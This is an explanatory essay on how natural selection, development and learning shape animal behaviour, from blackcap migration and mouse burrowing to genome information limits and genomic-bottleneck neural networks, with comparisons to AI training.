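# Evolved and learned behaviour: how natural selection shapes minds, and what this implies for comparisons with AI training

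## Selection, development and learning

Natural selection is a change in gene frequencies that occurs because carriers of some variants leave more copies than carriers of others. It acts on behaviour as well as anatomy, but genes affect behaviour indirectly, through the growth of a nervous system and, very often, a good deal of learning, which psychologists usually define as a lasting change in knowledge or behaviour caused by experience. Biologists and psychologists have argued for most of a century about how selection, development and learning fit together. The question also matters to artificial intelligence researchers, who often compare training an AI system to evolution, because the usefulness of that comparison depends on how selection on genes shapes behaviour.

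The question people tend to start with, whether a behaviour is evolved or learned, is usually a bad one. Belding's ground squirrels, burrowing rodents of western North America, treat their kin more gently than strangers, and they recognise kin by smell and by who shared their nest. Sisters that grew up apart and have never met fight less than unrelated squirrels that grew up apart, which is attributed to smell. Squirrels are also gentle with those they grew up with, related or not, and they have to learn who these are because they can't be born knowing which individuals will share their nest. Kin recognition in this species therefore can't be classed as simply evolved or learned, since only one of the two cues needs learning and both serve the same end.

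Relatives share many gene variants, so biologists measure reproductive success as inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effect on its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, on its relatives' offspring. A squirrel that injures its sister, for example, reduces its own inclusive fitness.

### Why a behaviour exists and how it comes about

An ultimate explanation of the squirrels' behaviour uses inclusive fitness to explain why the mechanism behind it exists, based on how that mechanism helped their ancestors reproduce. A proximate explanation uses odours, nestmates and nerve cells to explain how the mechanism develops and produces behaviour in the living animal. Learning is part of the proximate explanation.

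In *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy* (*American Psychologist*, 2025), the psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf argues that calling a behaviour evolved is a claim about its history and function. The behaviour may still require no learning, a little or a great deal. People nonetheless take the claim to mean that the behaviour involves no learning and is present from birth, but neither conclusion follows. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) make much the same point about psychology as a whole, arguing that making more room for evolution does not leave less room for culture, context or environment.

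In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the matter further, into four questions about any behaviour or organ. Two are ultimate (what is it for, and through what steps did it evolve?) and two are proximate (how does it work, and how does it develop in the individual?). The function of eyesight, for example, is to help an animal find food and avoid danger. Its evolutionary history explains why the vertebrate eye has a blind spot. The early eye had a layout that produced one, and no series of useful intermediate forms led to a layout without it. The mechanism includes a lens that focuses light on the retina. During development, a young animal's neurons need light to wire the eye to the brain properly. The fact that eyesight needs experience to develop does not lead anyone to doubt this account of its function.

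Evolutionists and students of learning can still disagree, because two proximate explanations can contradict each other, and Al-Shawaf grants that there are particular cases of conflict. For example, one biologist might hold that a mallard duckling recognises the call of adult mallards whatever it has heard before, while another holds that it must have heard something first. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb studied this question. *Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) reports his finding that ducklings recognise the adult call better if they have heard the sounds they themselves make inside the egg. Those sounds differ from the adult call in many ways, so the duckling is not simply memorising the call. Yet the experience does more than keep the duckling alive, since it improves recognition. This result does not fit a choice between "evolved" and "learned". Experimenters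 can instead ask which experience the behaviour needs and what that experience does.

### What people mean by "innate"

The word "innate" causes much of the confusion. Mameli and Bateson examined 26 possible definitions and found problems with all of them. Five meanings matter most here: a trait may be present at birth, unlearned, shared by all members of the species, hard to change, or shaped by selection. Writers often show that a trait is innate in one of these senses and then assume that it is innate in another.

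The different meanings of "innate" have little to do with one another. The human smile appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week of life, but it is not present at birth, and social life and culture later modify it greatly. Many human food preferences are malleable at first but hard to change once formed. Practically every child comes to believe that water is a liquid, but they learn this through experience with water.

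The osprey's fishing is the clearest example of how a behaviour could be typical of a species and a product of selection, yet learned and absent at birth. Ospreys snatch live fish from the surface of the water with their talons, a skill each young bird acquires through long and complicated learning. Mameli and Bateson suggest that a mutation may have enabled some ospreys to learn to catch fish, or inclined them to, and spread because these birds left more offspring than the rest. Later mutations that improved the learning could have spread in the same way. They present this account as a supposition, but it only has to be possible to show that selection can produce a learned behaviour.

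The inference from "selection shaped it" to "it is unlearned" therefore fails for the osprey. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, considers it highly unreliable for recent human adaptations in particular. Human childhood is long, and many skills depend on information passed down through culture. This information is not in the genes, and some of it is more than any individual could work out in a lifetime, so a simple choice between genes and individual learning leaves it out.

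People often confuse these five notions with a sixth, heritability. In the broad sense, heritability is the ratio H² = V_G / V_P, where V_P is the total variance of a trait in a population and V_G is the part of that variance due to genetic differences. It describes differences between individuals at a given time, and it can be zero even for a trait that is clearly not learned. Mameli and Bateson imagine a population in which everyone has two legs except those who have lost one in an accident. All the variation in leg number comes from accidents, so the heritability of having two legs is zero.

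In the 1930s the ethologist Konrad Lorenz held that every basic unit of behaviour is either instinctive or acquired. Daniel Lehrman replied in 1953 that every trait has to develop, whatever its evolutionary past, and that experience affects development in ways that are easy to miss. Tinbergen, who had worked within Lorenz's programme, came to agree that the distinction was a poor tool for studying behaviour. In 1965 Lorenz accepted that all behaviour needs an environment in which to develop, but he maintained that one can still ask where its fit to that environment comes from, and that there are only two possible sources, selection acting on the genome and the individual's interactions with its surroundings.

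Lorenz was partly right. Shea's example is a hummingbird, the purple-throated carib. The males grow bills that match the short, straight flowers of one plant, and the females grow longer, curved bills that match the curved flowers of another. The match comes from past selection, which made the variants that happened to fit more common, and not from the growing bird's contact with the flowers. Mameli and Bateson nevertheless reject Lorenz's definition, because it relies on the idea of information stored in genes, and they find no satisfactory account of that idea. Shea believes he can supply one, but he would use it to replace the concept of innateness rather than defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, some would go further and drop the distinction from science. For most purposes it is enough to name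 the property one means. For example, one can say that a behaviour develops without a certain experience, and leave open whether it is universal or hard to change.

### Four routes from selection to behaviour

Selection can shape what an animal does by at least four routes.

Natural selection can build a behaviour directly, as a *developmental regularity*. This is a behaviour or preference that normal growth produces in nearly every member of a species, or of one sex or form, without the relevant experience. For example, chicks and kittens raised in the dark try to escape the first time they see a shape loom towards them.

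Natural selection can produce a *decision rule*, an inherited mapping from a cue or bodily state to an action or a path of development (if X, do Y). For example, whether a male dung beetle grows horns depends largely on its nutrition as a juvenile, and the result is permanent.

It can steer learning. In *guided learning*, inherited biases fix what an animal attends to, what it associates with what, or when it learns.

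Selection can also fix an end and leave the means open. An *evolved goal* is an inherited signal that marks some states as better than others and so directs learning and planning towards them. A *learned strategy* is a way of reaching such a goal that an individual acquires during its lifetime. Al-Shawaf describes human reward in these terms. Pleasure ordinarily pushes people towards good food and friendship, by whatever means they have found to work. Opioids trigger the same mechanism, and people learn to seek them.

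This division derives from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's 1974 distinction between closed and open programs of behaviour. Experience can do little to change a closed program, but it fills in part of an open one. Imprinting in geese is an example of an open program. Goslings are born with a rule to follow something, and experience determines what they follow, which is why a line of them walked after Lorenz. Mayr wrote that an open program "is by no means a tabula rasa", because it takes in some kinds of information more easily than others. Developmental regularities are closed in his sense, and guided learning and evolved goals are open. Decision rules fit the scheme less well. The dung beetle's rule is completely closed, yet the behaviour it produces depends on the beetle's surroundings, which is one reason to treat such rules as a separate category.

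The four routes are points on a continuum, and real behaviour combines them. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. An infant will give the eagle call for the wrong kind of bird, but not for a snake or a land mammal. Growth sets up this broad category, and the infant learns from experience to limit the call to the right targets. Al-Shawaf cautions that behaviours requiring more learning are no less evolved than those requiring less, because selection also shaped the learning machinery.

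### How a rat chooses its food

Rats eat almost anything, so they can find food in most places but can also poison themselves there. Al-Shawaf, drawing on work by Charles Gallistel, Paul Rozin and James Kalat, describes how they cope, and all four routes play a part.

Rats have an inborn liking for sweet tastes and dislike of bitter ones. Sweet things tend to provide energy, and bitter things tend to be alkaloid poisons. This preference develops reliably, and it also works as an evolved goal, because a rat can learn to seek out a taste it finds good in itself. But some bitter foods are safe and some sweet ones are not, so rats have to learn about particular foods by eating them.

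The rat prefers familiar foods to new ones, and when it does try a new food, it eats only a little. It will eat a new food together with a familiar one, but it does not try two new foods in the same meal. It also leaves a long gap between meals. Each of these habits has the form of a decision rule, such as "if the food is new, hold back" or "if you have just eaten, wait", which the rat can follow without understanding why it is a good idea.

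The first two habits limit the damage. A small helping of something toxic may make the rat mildly ill without killing it, and the illness teaches it to avoid that food. The other two help the rat work out which food made it ill, though they offer little protection against the poison already eaten. If a rat eats new foods A and B together and falls sick, it cannot tell whether A, B or both were responsible. If A was new and B was something it had eaten safely many times before, A is the more likely cause. Al-Shawaf compares this to the experimenter's practice of changing one variable at a time. The wait between meals has the same purpose, because illness from food can take hours to develop, and eating another new food in the meantime would make the cause unclear again.

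The rat then learns to avoid the new food and goes on eating the familiar one. This learning is guided by an inherited disposition to connect sickness with tastes rather than with lights or noises, as experiments on taste aversion have shown. The rat ends up with a set of foods that it knows to be safe where it lives. This diet is a learned strategy, and a rat with the same inherited equipment living somewhere else would learn a different one.

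Sorting the parts this way takes some judgement. The long gap between meals has the form of a decision rule, but it could also count as part of guided learning, since it helps determine which food the rat can associate with an illness. Al-Shawaf also states the habits as general rules, without figures for how strictly rats follow them. A habit that helps learning may have other causes too. For example, a rat might space its meals partly to aid digestion. Still, it seems clear that the parts depend on one another and on the fact that bad food usually makes a rat ill before it has eaten much else, so they would not protect it from a poison that took several days to act.

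## Behaviour that develops without the relevant experience

Some behaviours develop reliably and work the first time an animal needs them. A young warbler can set off on its first migration with no older bird to follow, and a mouse that has never touched soil can dig the burrow typical of its species.

To show that a behaviour develops without the relevant experience, an experimenter has to think of the experience that could have taught it and keep the animal from having it. This is hard because even an animal raised alone grew inside an egg or a womb and usually had a parent for a while. Experimenters can also cross populations that behave differently and observe the offspring, or swap young between parents and see whether they behave like their birth parents or their foster parents.

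### From genes to a working circuit

A gene is, roughly, a stretch of DNA from which a cell can make a protein, not a description of a burrow or a flight path. Nearly all the cells of an embryo carry the same genes, but they become different kinds of cell because they use different ones. Some proteins switch other genes on or off, and the amounts of these proteins vary across the embryo. A cell's position therefore helps determine whether it becomes, for example, a light-sensitive cell in the eye or a nerve cell in the midbrain.

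A young nerve cell grows a long fibre towards other cells. Molecules on the surfaces the fibre passes bind to proteins at its tip and attract or repel it. Both the retina and the midbrain carry such molecules in gradients, so fibres from neighbouring parts of the retina end up in neighbouring parts of the midbrain. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry showed that this can happen even when the resulting wiring is useless. He cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, rotated their eyes by half a turn and let the fibres grow back. The fibres returned to their old targets, so the frogs lunged at the ground when a fly was above them, and they did not learn to correct the error.

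The connections from eye to brain first form a coarse map of the retina, which nervous activity sharpens before the animal can see. In a newborn mouse, whose eyes are still closed, waves of firing spread across the retina without any light to cause them, so neighbouring cells fire at about the same time. Connections that are active together tend to grow stronger while others weaken, so each midbrain cell keeps its inputs from one small patch of retina. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the waves, the map stays coarse. The brain later uses much the same process to learn from experience, but these waves come from the animal itself and carry no information about the outside world.

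By the time a mouse's eyes open, its brain has a circuit that can respond to things it has never encountered, so it can flee from the first hawk it sees. A dark shape expanding overhead excites cells in the superior colliculus, the upper part of the midbrain, which receives signals from the eye. These cells pass the signal to deeper regions that can set off running.

The embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term *canalization* in 1942 for development that reaches the same result despite disturbance. He later compared development to a ball rolling down a valley, where the slope brings the ball back after a small push. In the nervous system, some of this stability comes from guidance molecules with overlapping effects, so losing one does limited damage. Some comes from overproduction, since the embryo makes more nerve cells than it needs and those that fail to connect die.

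A behaviour is canalized only against particular disturbances, and it may still depend on experience. For example, hearing their own sounds inside the egg helps ducklings recognize the adult call that Gottlieb studied. Nearly every duckling in nature has this experience, so the recognition develops reliably. Reliability alone cannot show that a behaviour is unlearned.

### The direction of a blackcap's first migration

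The blackcap is a small songbird common in European woods. In autumn, blackcaps from south-western Germany fly south-west to the western Mediterranean. Those from eastern Austria fly south-east, round the eastern end of the Mediterranean, and then turn south towards East Africa. Like most songbirds that migrate at night, young blackcaps travel independently of experienced adults.

During the migration season, caged birds hop and flutter in roughly the direction they would fly if free. Helbig (1996), in *Genetic basis, mode of inheritance and evolutionary changes of migratory directions*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues hand-raised nestlings from a German and an Austrian population and tested them at the same site under identical conditions. The two groups chose directions about 90 degrees apart, as the wild populations do. Midway through the season, the Austrian birds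 also shifted about 45 degrees clockwise, which matches the turn that wild Austrian birds make on their way round the Mediterranean. The German birds did not shift.

Neither group had migrated or followed a bird that had, so they had not learned their directions on the journey. Their first days in the nest might still have caused the difference between them. Helbig (1991), in *Inheritance of migratory direction in a bird species*, paired German birds with Austrian ones in outdoor aviaries. The 35 mixed pairs produced 68 young, which he tested in their first autumn. Their average direction lay between those of the two parental groups and differed significantly from both.

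These young birds are unlikely to have learned an intermediate direction, since neither parent's population uses it. A wild blackcap flying that way would probably cross the Alps and the Mediterranean and might end up in a very dry part of North Africa. The birds had seen the natural sky before the tests, so experience may have helped them use it as a compass. But this would not explain why birds with the same view of the sky chose different directions according to their parentage.

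Helbig and Peter Berthold also bred a second generation, 26 young from seven pairs of these hybrids. The directions of these young were much more scattered than those of the first generation, which suggests that a few genes have large effects. In that case, some birds inherit mostly "German" variants and others mostly "Austrian" ones, whereas with many genes of small effect, most birds would stay near the middle. Helbig thought the results were hard to tell apart from those of a single gene, although 26 birds is a small sample for that conclusion.

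Migratory direction also develops reliably without practice. Blackcaps that spent their first two years in captivity, and so missed their first migration, still chose an appropriate direction in their second autumn.

### Burrows dug by mice that had never seen sand

Two closely related North American mice dig different burrows. The oldfield mouse, which lives in open country in the south-eastern United States, digs a long entrance tunnel to its nest and a second tunnel from the nest to just below the surface. It can break out through the second tunnel when a snake comes in by the entrance. The deer mouse digs a short burrow with a single tunnel. The two species can interbreed, so researchers can analyse the difference in behaviour genetically.

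Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, first measured wild burrows at eight sites. The burrows averaged 181 cm in total length, with no significant difference between sites despite their different soils. Depth varied more with conditions, since the mice dug shallower burrows in compact, silty soil.

In the laboratory, researchers placed mice one at a time in an enclosure with 700 kg of hard-packed sand, left each there for about 46 hours, and then filled the burrow with foam to make a cast. Each mouse had three trials. The mice had grown up in captivity and had never dug a burrow or touched sand, yet each species dug its own kind of burrow, and only the oldfield mice made escape tunnels.

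The researchers then crossed a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse. All 13 hybrid offspring dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were as long as those of oldfield mice. The oldfield variants are therefore dominant, meaning one copy is enough to produce the effect. The researchers next mated the hybrids with deer mice, which produced 272 young with varied mixtures of the two species' genes. About one in eight of these dug an entrance tunnel of oldfield length, and 46 per cent dug an escape tunnel.

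These proportions suggest how many regions of the genome matter. A young mouse from the second cross has an even chance of inheriting the oldfield variant in any one region. If a full-length tunnel requires the variants in three separate regions, the chance of inheriting all of them is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 34 mice out of 272, which is close to the 36 the researchers counted. If an escape tunnel requires the variant in only one region, about half the mice should dig an escape tunnel.

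Weber and colleagues checked this by comparing the mice's burrows with their DNA at 526 places. They found three regions linked to the length of the entrance tunnel and a fourth, on a different chromosome from the other three, linked to the escape tunnel. Each oldfield variant for length added about 3 cm. The two features were only weakly correlated, so a mouse could inherit one without the other, and the complex burrow may have evolved as separate parts were added.

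The mapping is less certain than the result of the cross. A region can contain many genes, and the three regions linked to length together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in length. Much of the rest is probably not genetic, because the same mouse digs differently from one trial to the next. The region linked to the escape tunnel explained about 6 per cent of the variation in whether mice dug one.

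The experiment rules out the possibility that the mice learned to dig by practising or by copying other mice. It provides weaker evidence against an effect of early care, since the pure-bred mice had presumably been raised by parents of their own species. The hybrids are some evidence against such an effect, because they dug like their father's species although their mother was a deer mouse.

Fostering is a more direct test. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, swapped pups between the two species. Oldfield mice raised by deer mice dug escape tunnels in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 22 of 53 for those raised by their own parents. Deer mice raised by oldfield mice never dug one. Fostering starts after birth, so it cannot rule out an influence from the womb, but the hybrids in the earlier experiment had developed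 inside a deer mouse. Together, the two studies make it very unlikely that the difference between the species is learned.

Metz and colleagues also found that oldfield mice dug complete burrows as early as 17 days of age, before they are usually weaned, while no deer mouse dug one before day 27. The early burrows were small versions of the adult ones. Oldfield pups are smaller than deer mouse pups of the same age and ran less on a wheel, so greater strength or general activity does not explain why they dig earlier.

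In a new set of 60 mice from the second type of cross, those that dug early also dug longer burrows as adults, and one of the four regions from the earlier study was linked to both traits. The other three showed no significant effect, perhaps because the sample was too small. Metz and colleagues suggest that the genetic variants may affect how strongly a mouse is driven to dig. If this is right, part of the difference between a short tunnel and a long one could come from a change in motivation, without an inherited plan of the longer tunnel. This would not by itself explain the escape tunnel.

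### The same threat, two responses

The same two species also respond differently to threats from above. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, put laboratory-born mice in an arena under a screen showing a dark disc that expanded rapidly, as a diving bird of prey would appear to. Deer mice, which live among dense vegetation, mostly ran, while oldfield mice mostly froze.

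The researchers then varied the strength of the threat by changing the disc's contrast against its background. At 32 per cent contrast, 10 of 27 deer mice and 12 of 41 oldfield mice ran. At 72 per cent, 24 of 25 deer mice ran, but only 6 of 28 oldfield mice. At full contrast the figures were 25 of 27 and 22 of 32, which is not a significant difference, although the oldfield mice took longer to start. Both species therefore can freeze or run, but oldfield mice need a stronger threat before they switch from freezing to running. A harsh rising sound produced a similar difference, so the cause is probably not in the eye.

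Brain recordings supported the same conclusion. Cells in the part of the superior colliculus that receives signals from the eye were about equally sensitive to contrast in both species. The species differed further along the pathway, in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, which helps to start an escape. Activity there rose and fell with running speed in deer mice but was barely related to it in oldfield mice.

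Baier and colleagues then used a virus to make cells in this region responsive to light and switched them on through an optical fibre. Deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice to slow down. In another experiment, they quietened the region with a drug, and deer mice then started running roughly as late as oldfield mice normally do. Both species could still escape, so other pathways must also be able to start a run.

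This is strong evidence about where in the brain the difference lies, but weaker evidence about how it arose. The mice had never met a predator, and most of the behavioural tests used animals that were seeing the stimulus for the first time, which rules out learning from attacks. But a comparison between two species cannot by itself separate the effects of genes from those of early rearing, and a difference in the brain could still be learned, because learning changes the brain too. An inherited difference seems most likely, given what fostering showed about burrowing in the same animals. Crossing the two species, or fostering pups between them, and then measuring escape behaviour would test this properly.

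### The goose's egg and the wasp's cricket

The early ethologists studied the form of such behaviours as well as their origin. In 1938 Lorenz and Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of its nest. The goose stretches out its neck, places its bill beyond the egg and pulls the egg back with the underside of the bill. If someone takes the egg away after the goose has begun, the goose usually keeps drawing its bill back to the nest.

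This became the standard example of a *fixed action pattern*, a movement that takes much the same form in every member of a species and runs to completion once a particular stimulus has triggered it. Only part of the behaviour is fixed, however. An egg wobbles as it rolls, and the goose makes small sideways movements to keep it on course. These corrections depend on feedback from the egg and largely stop when it is gone, but the goose keeps pulling towards the nest.

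However, a movement that runs to completion may still have been learned. Someone who has typed the same password for years may finish typing it even after noticing that the wrong window is open. The goose's persistence is evidence about how the movement works, but it takes rearing experiments to find out whether the goose learned it.

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of mindless repetition, but the usual version of the story is wrong. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for its young, drags it to the burrow, leaves it on the threshold and briefly goes inside before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. In the popular account, this can continue for ever, and one wasp did it forty times. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have used the story for decades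 as proof that insects behave like machines.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the account back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did report forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps at a second colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the test on a related wasp over several days, and it broke the routine after four to seven repetitions. A popular science book of 1931 mentioned both Fabre's result and theirs. The engineer Dean Wooldridge appears to have taken the story from that book, but he left out the Peckhams in his own book of 1963, and cognitive scientists went on to quote Wooldridge.

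In 1985 Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, moving the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten ended the repetition by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four dropped out for other reasons. The repetition is common enough that Fabre need not have been careless in reporting it, but it is far from universal.

The wasp's repeated visit to its burrow may also be less foolish than it looks. Keijzer cites work by Walter Teschner on related wasps, some of which use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that they come out facing their prey. Such a wasp has to find another way to turn before it can skip the visit. Brockmann thought that in the species she studied, the habit helps keep prey from getting stuck, which can easily happen if it is badly positioned when the wasp pulls it in. An inherited routine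 can leave room for adjustment, and one has to know what each step does before calling its repetition pointless.

### What a newly hatched chick still needs

Behaviour that develops without the relevant experience still depends on the environment. Every animal in these experiments had warmth, food and oxygen, and some needed more specific things. *The influence of premigratory experience on the migratory orientation of birds* describes hand-raised birds of several species that had no access to the sun or stars, but could still find the right autumn direction with the earth's magnetic field as their only cue. The birds had inherited this direction, but they needed the field to tell where north was so that they could follow it.

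A chick can see and walk within hours of hatching and can live without its mother, so experimenters can control nearly everything it sees from the start. Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them patterns of moving dots. The chicks tended to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen rather than dots that moved at random, but they were just as willing to approach dots that moved like a walking cat. Even without visual experience, chicks apparently develop an attraction to the way animals move. This is normally enough to bring a chick to its mother, because she is the nearest moving animal.

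Other preferences develop without the relevant experience but may not appear unless the animal gets some other stimulation. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis studied young chicks' preference for a stuffed hen over an artificial object such as a red box. Chicks raised in darkness developed the preference if they had been handled or had spent time in a running wheel, but chicks left undisturbed in the dark did not reliably do so. Running in a wheel gives a chick no information about what a hen looks like, so it seems to start or support the preference's development without determining what the chick will prefer.

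Experience can also shape what an animal is able to recognise. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only objects were images on screens. Chicks that had watched an object turn smoothly could later recognise it from new angles, while those that had seen its views in a scrambled order did much worse. The chicks were learning from the order of the views, although this learning depends on a visual system already prepared for it.

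A rearing experiment can therefore show only that a behaviour does not need the experience the experimenter removed. The blackcaps needed no guide and the mice needed no experience of sand, but neither finding implies that the animals would behave normally if raised in complete isolation.

### When the behaviour stops paying

A behaviour that develops without experience may also continue when experience shows that it no longer works. In the 1950s the Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck caught several thousand starlings on their autumn migration through Holland and had them flown 800 km off their route. Helbig reports that after their release, young birds on their first migration kept flying west-south-west, as they had before, although this no longer led to their normal winter quarters. Adults turned north-west towards northern France and southern England, where they had spent at least one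 winter. The young had inherited a direction and a rough distance, but only the adults had learned where the destination was.

If learning does not correct such a behaviour, only selection can, and it works by replacing individuals over generations. This can be fairly quick when useful variants already exist. Before 1960 blackcaps were rare in Britain in winter, but by the late 1980s thousands wintered there. Ringing showed that many came from continental Europe, where most of their neighbours still flew south-west. Berthold, Helbig and their colleagues caught 40 of these winter visitors, bred from them in Germany and tested 41 of the young. These headed west-north-west, towards Britain, while a control group from south-western Germany headed south-west.

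In some continental populations, the share of birds flying west or north-west rose from almost nothing to 7–11 per cent in about three decades. Helbig thinks a few birds had probably always flown this way, and that milder winters and garden bird tables allowed more of them to survive. They also have up to 1,500 km less to fly and probably get back earlier in spring, so they can take the best territories and mate with one another.

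The blackcaps that breed in Britain have been slower to change. When Helbig wrote in 1996, they were apparently still leaving every autumn, even though thousands of continental blackcaps were finding enough food there in winter. He suspected that giving up migration takes more genetic change than altering its direction.

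## How much behaviour a genome can specify

Blackcaps inherit a migratory direction, and oldfield mice inherit a way of digging burrows. Everything an animal inherits genetically has to fit in its genome, which holds little information compared with the brain it helps to build.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can carry at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Even at one bit per synapse, describing them all would take about 16,000 times as many bits as the genome can carry.

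Specifying a connection takes more than one bit, because a list of connections has to identify the cell each one leads to. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 100 trillion synapses this comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, without counting the strength of each connection. These are round numbers, but no likely correction would close the gap, especially as the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

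The genome of a small enough animal has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that a table of which neurons connect to which would need only 302², or about 90,000, bits. The worm's genome could hold some 2,000 copies of that table. The human genome is only about thirty times the size of the worm's, but the human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons.

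### What the gap rules out

A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible versions. With 6.2 billion bits, a human-sized genome can therefore distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion starting brains. This is a tiny fraction of the 2 to the power of 100 trillion patterns that 100 trillion synapses would allow at one bit each. Genes alone can specify only patterns of connections that have a short description.

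Short rules can specify some very large patterns of wiring. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, a rule that is the same length whether the grid has a hundred cells or a hundred billion. Similarly, chemical gradients of a few molecules guide a great many fibres from the eye to the midbrain. Each exception to a regular pattern lengthens the description, so much of the finer detail has to come from nervous activity, experience or chance.

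The size of the genome does not settle how much behaviour is inherited, though people sometimes argue as if it did. A comment on the essay *The heritability of human values* compares some 25,000 genes with 100 trillion synapses. It suggests that describing the brain's inherited reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. That may be right, but it does not follow from the size of the genome. A few thousand lines of code take up less than a megabyte, so the genome has room for a far more elaborate description.

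### Zador's case for inherited wiring

Zador thinks that animals rely heavily on wiring rules in the genome. His main evidence is how soon after birth they can function. He contrasts animals with artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers through weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. One system for answering questions about images was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every three seconds, day and night, would need about a year to collect as many answers.

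Some AI researchers concluded that animals must have a much better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doubts that this fully explains animal behaviour, since a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt. He argues that such animals start with highly structured brains, citing the burrowing mice as an example. Learning then builds on this structure. Rats, for instance, have "place cells" that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be inherited, but the animal makes a map of each new place as it encounters it.

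Zador also suggests that a small genome may be an advantage. A model with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it memorises the examples it learned from and then fails on new ones. A small genome cannot store every accidental detail of the ancestors' surroundings, so it should favour rules that work widely. He argues that selection could have produced a larger genome, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences, which add little information.

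His examples are strong evidence that inherited wiring matters a great deal. He also claims that it accounts for *most* animal behaviour, but the examples do not show this, because he does not say how to count behaviours.

### A small network that builds a large one

Compact rules can describe a grid, but a grid does nothing useful. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues asked whether such rules could also produce a network that performs a task well before it has any training of its own. In their method, a large "p-network" (for phenotype) does the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) generates the p-network's weights.

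Every unit in the large network has a binary label, which stands in for the molecules on a nerve cell's surface. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected units sets all the connection strengths in the large network.

The researchers began with random weights in the large network and trained it briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. It was too small to do this exactly, so it produced an approximation, which became the large network's starting point for the next round. For the simplest task they ran 500 rounds. In mathematical terms, they wanted to minimise

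J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the large network's error immediately after the small network G has generated it, H(G) is the amount of information in G, and γ sets the trade-off between the two. In practice they fixed the size of G and reduced the error as far as they could.

They tried this on two standard sets of images, each with ten categories, so that guessing gives 10 per cent.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy of a normally trained network |
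|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, small networks with 1,973 adjustable numbers in total generated a network with 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the network's accuracy depended on which units had which connections.

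The method also worked for networks that learn from reward. On the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to its best up to about 3,500-fold compression. Networks controlling a simulated running animal could be compressed much less, and the main results for that task used 4.9-fold compression. When networks learned the task from scratch, the animal often tumbled along or slid on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With the compressed networks, it ran normally, and these networks adapted faster than uncompressed ones when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

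Other tests only partly supported the idea that compression keeps what is general. A network generated for the colour photographs learned to read house numbers after about one pass through the training images, compared with about 20 for a random network. Copying every weight from the trained network did no better, although it transferred 92 times as many numbers. But a network generated for handwritten digits learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. On the original photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn any faster.

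The compression ratios are impressive, but trained networks are so redundant that a standard pruning method can remove 90 per cent of their weights with little loss. Nobody knows whether the inherited wiring of a mammal's brain would compress as well. Shuvaev and colleagues' method also copies what the large network has learned back into its "genome", whereas a mouse's practice at digging does not rewrite the genes it passes on. They acknowledge this difference but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Their experiment shows that compact rules for competent networks exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them.

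In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025), each network inherited its parent's weights from before the parent had learned anything, with small random changes. Its score after a period of training affected its chance of leaving offspring. After 2,000 generations, networks evolved to balance a pole were no better before training than networks that had not evolved. Both kept the pole up for fewer than seven time steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. On a different task, matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations cut the training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

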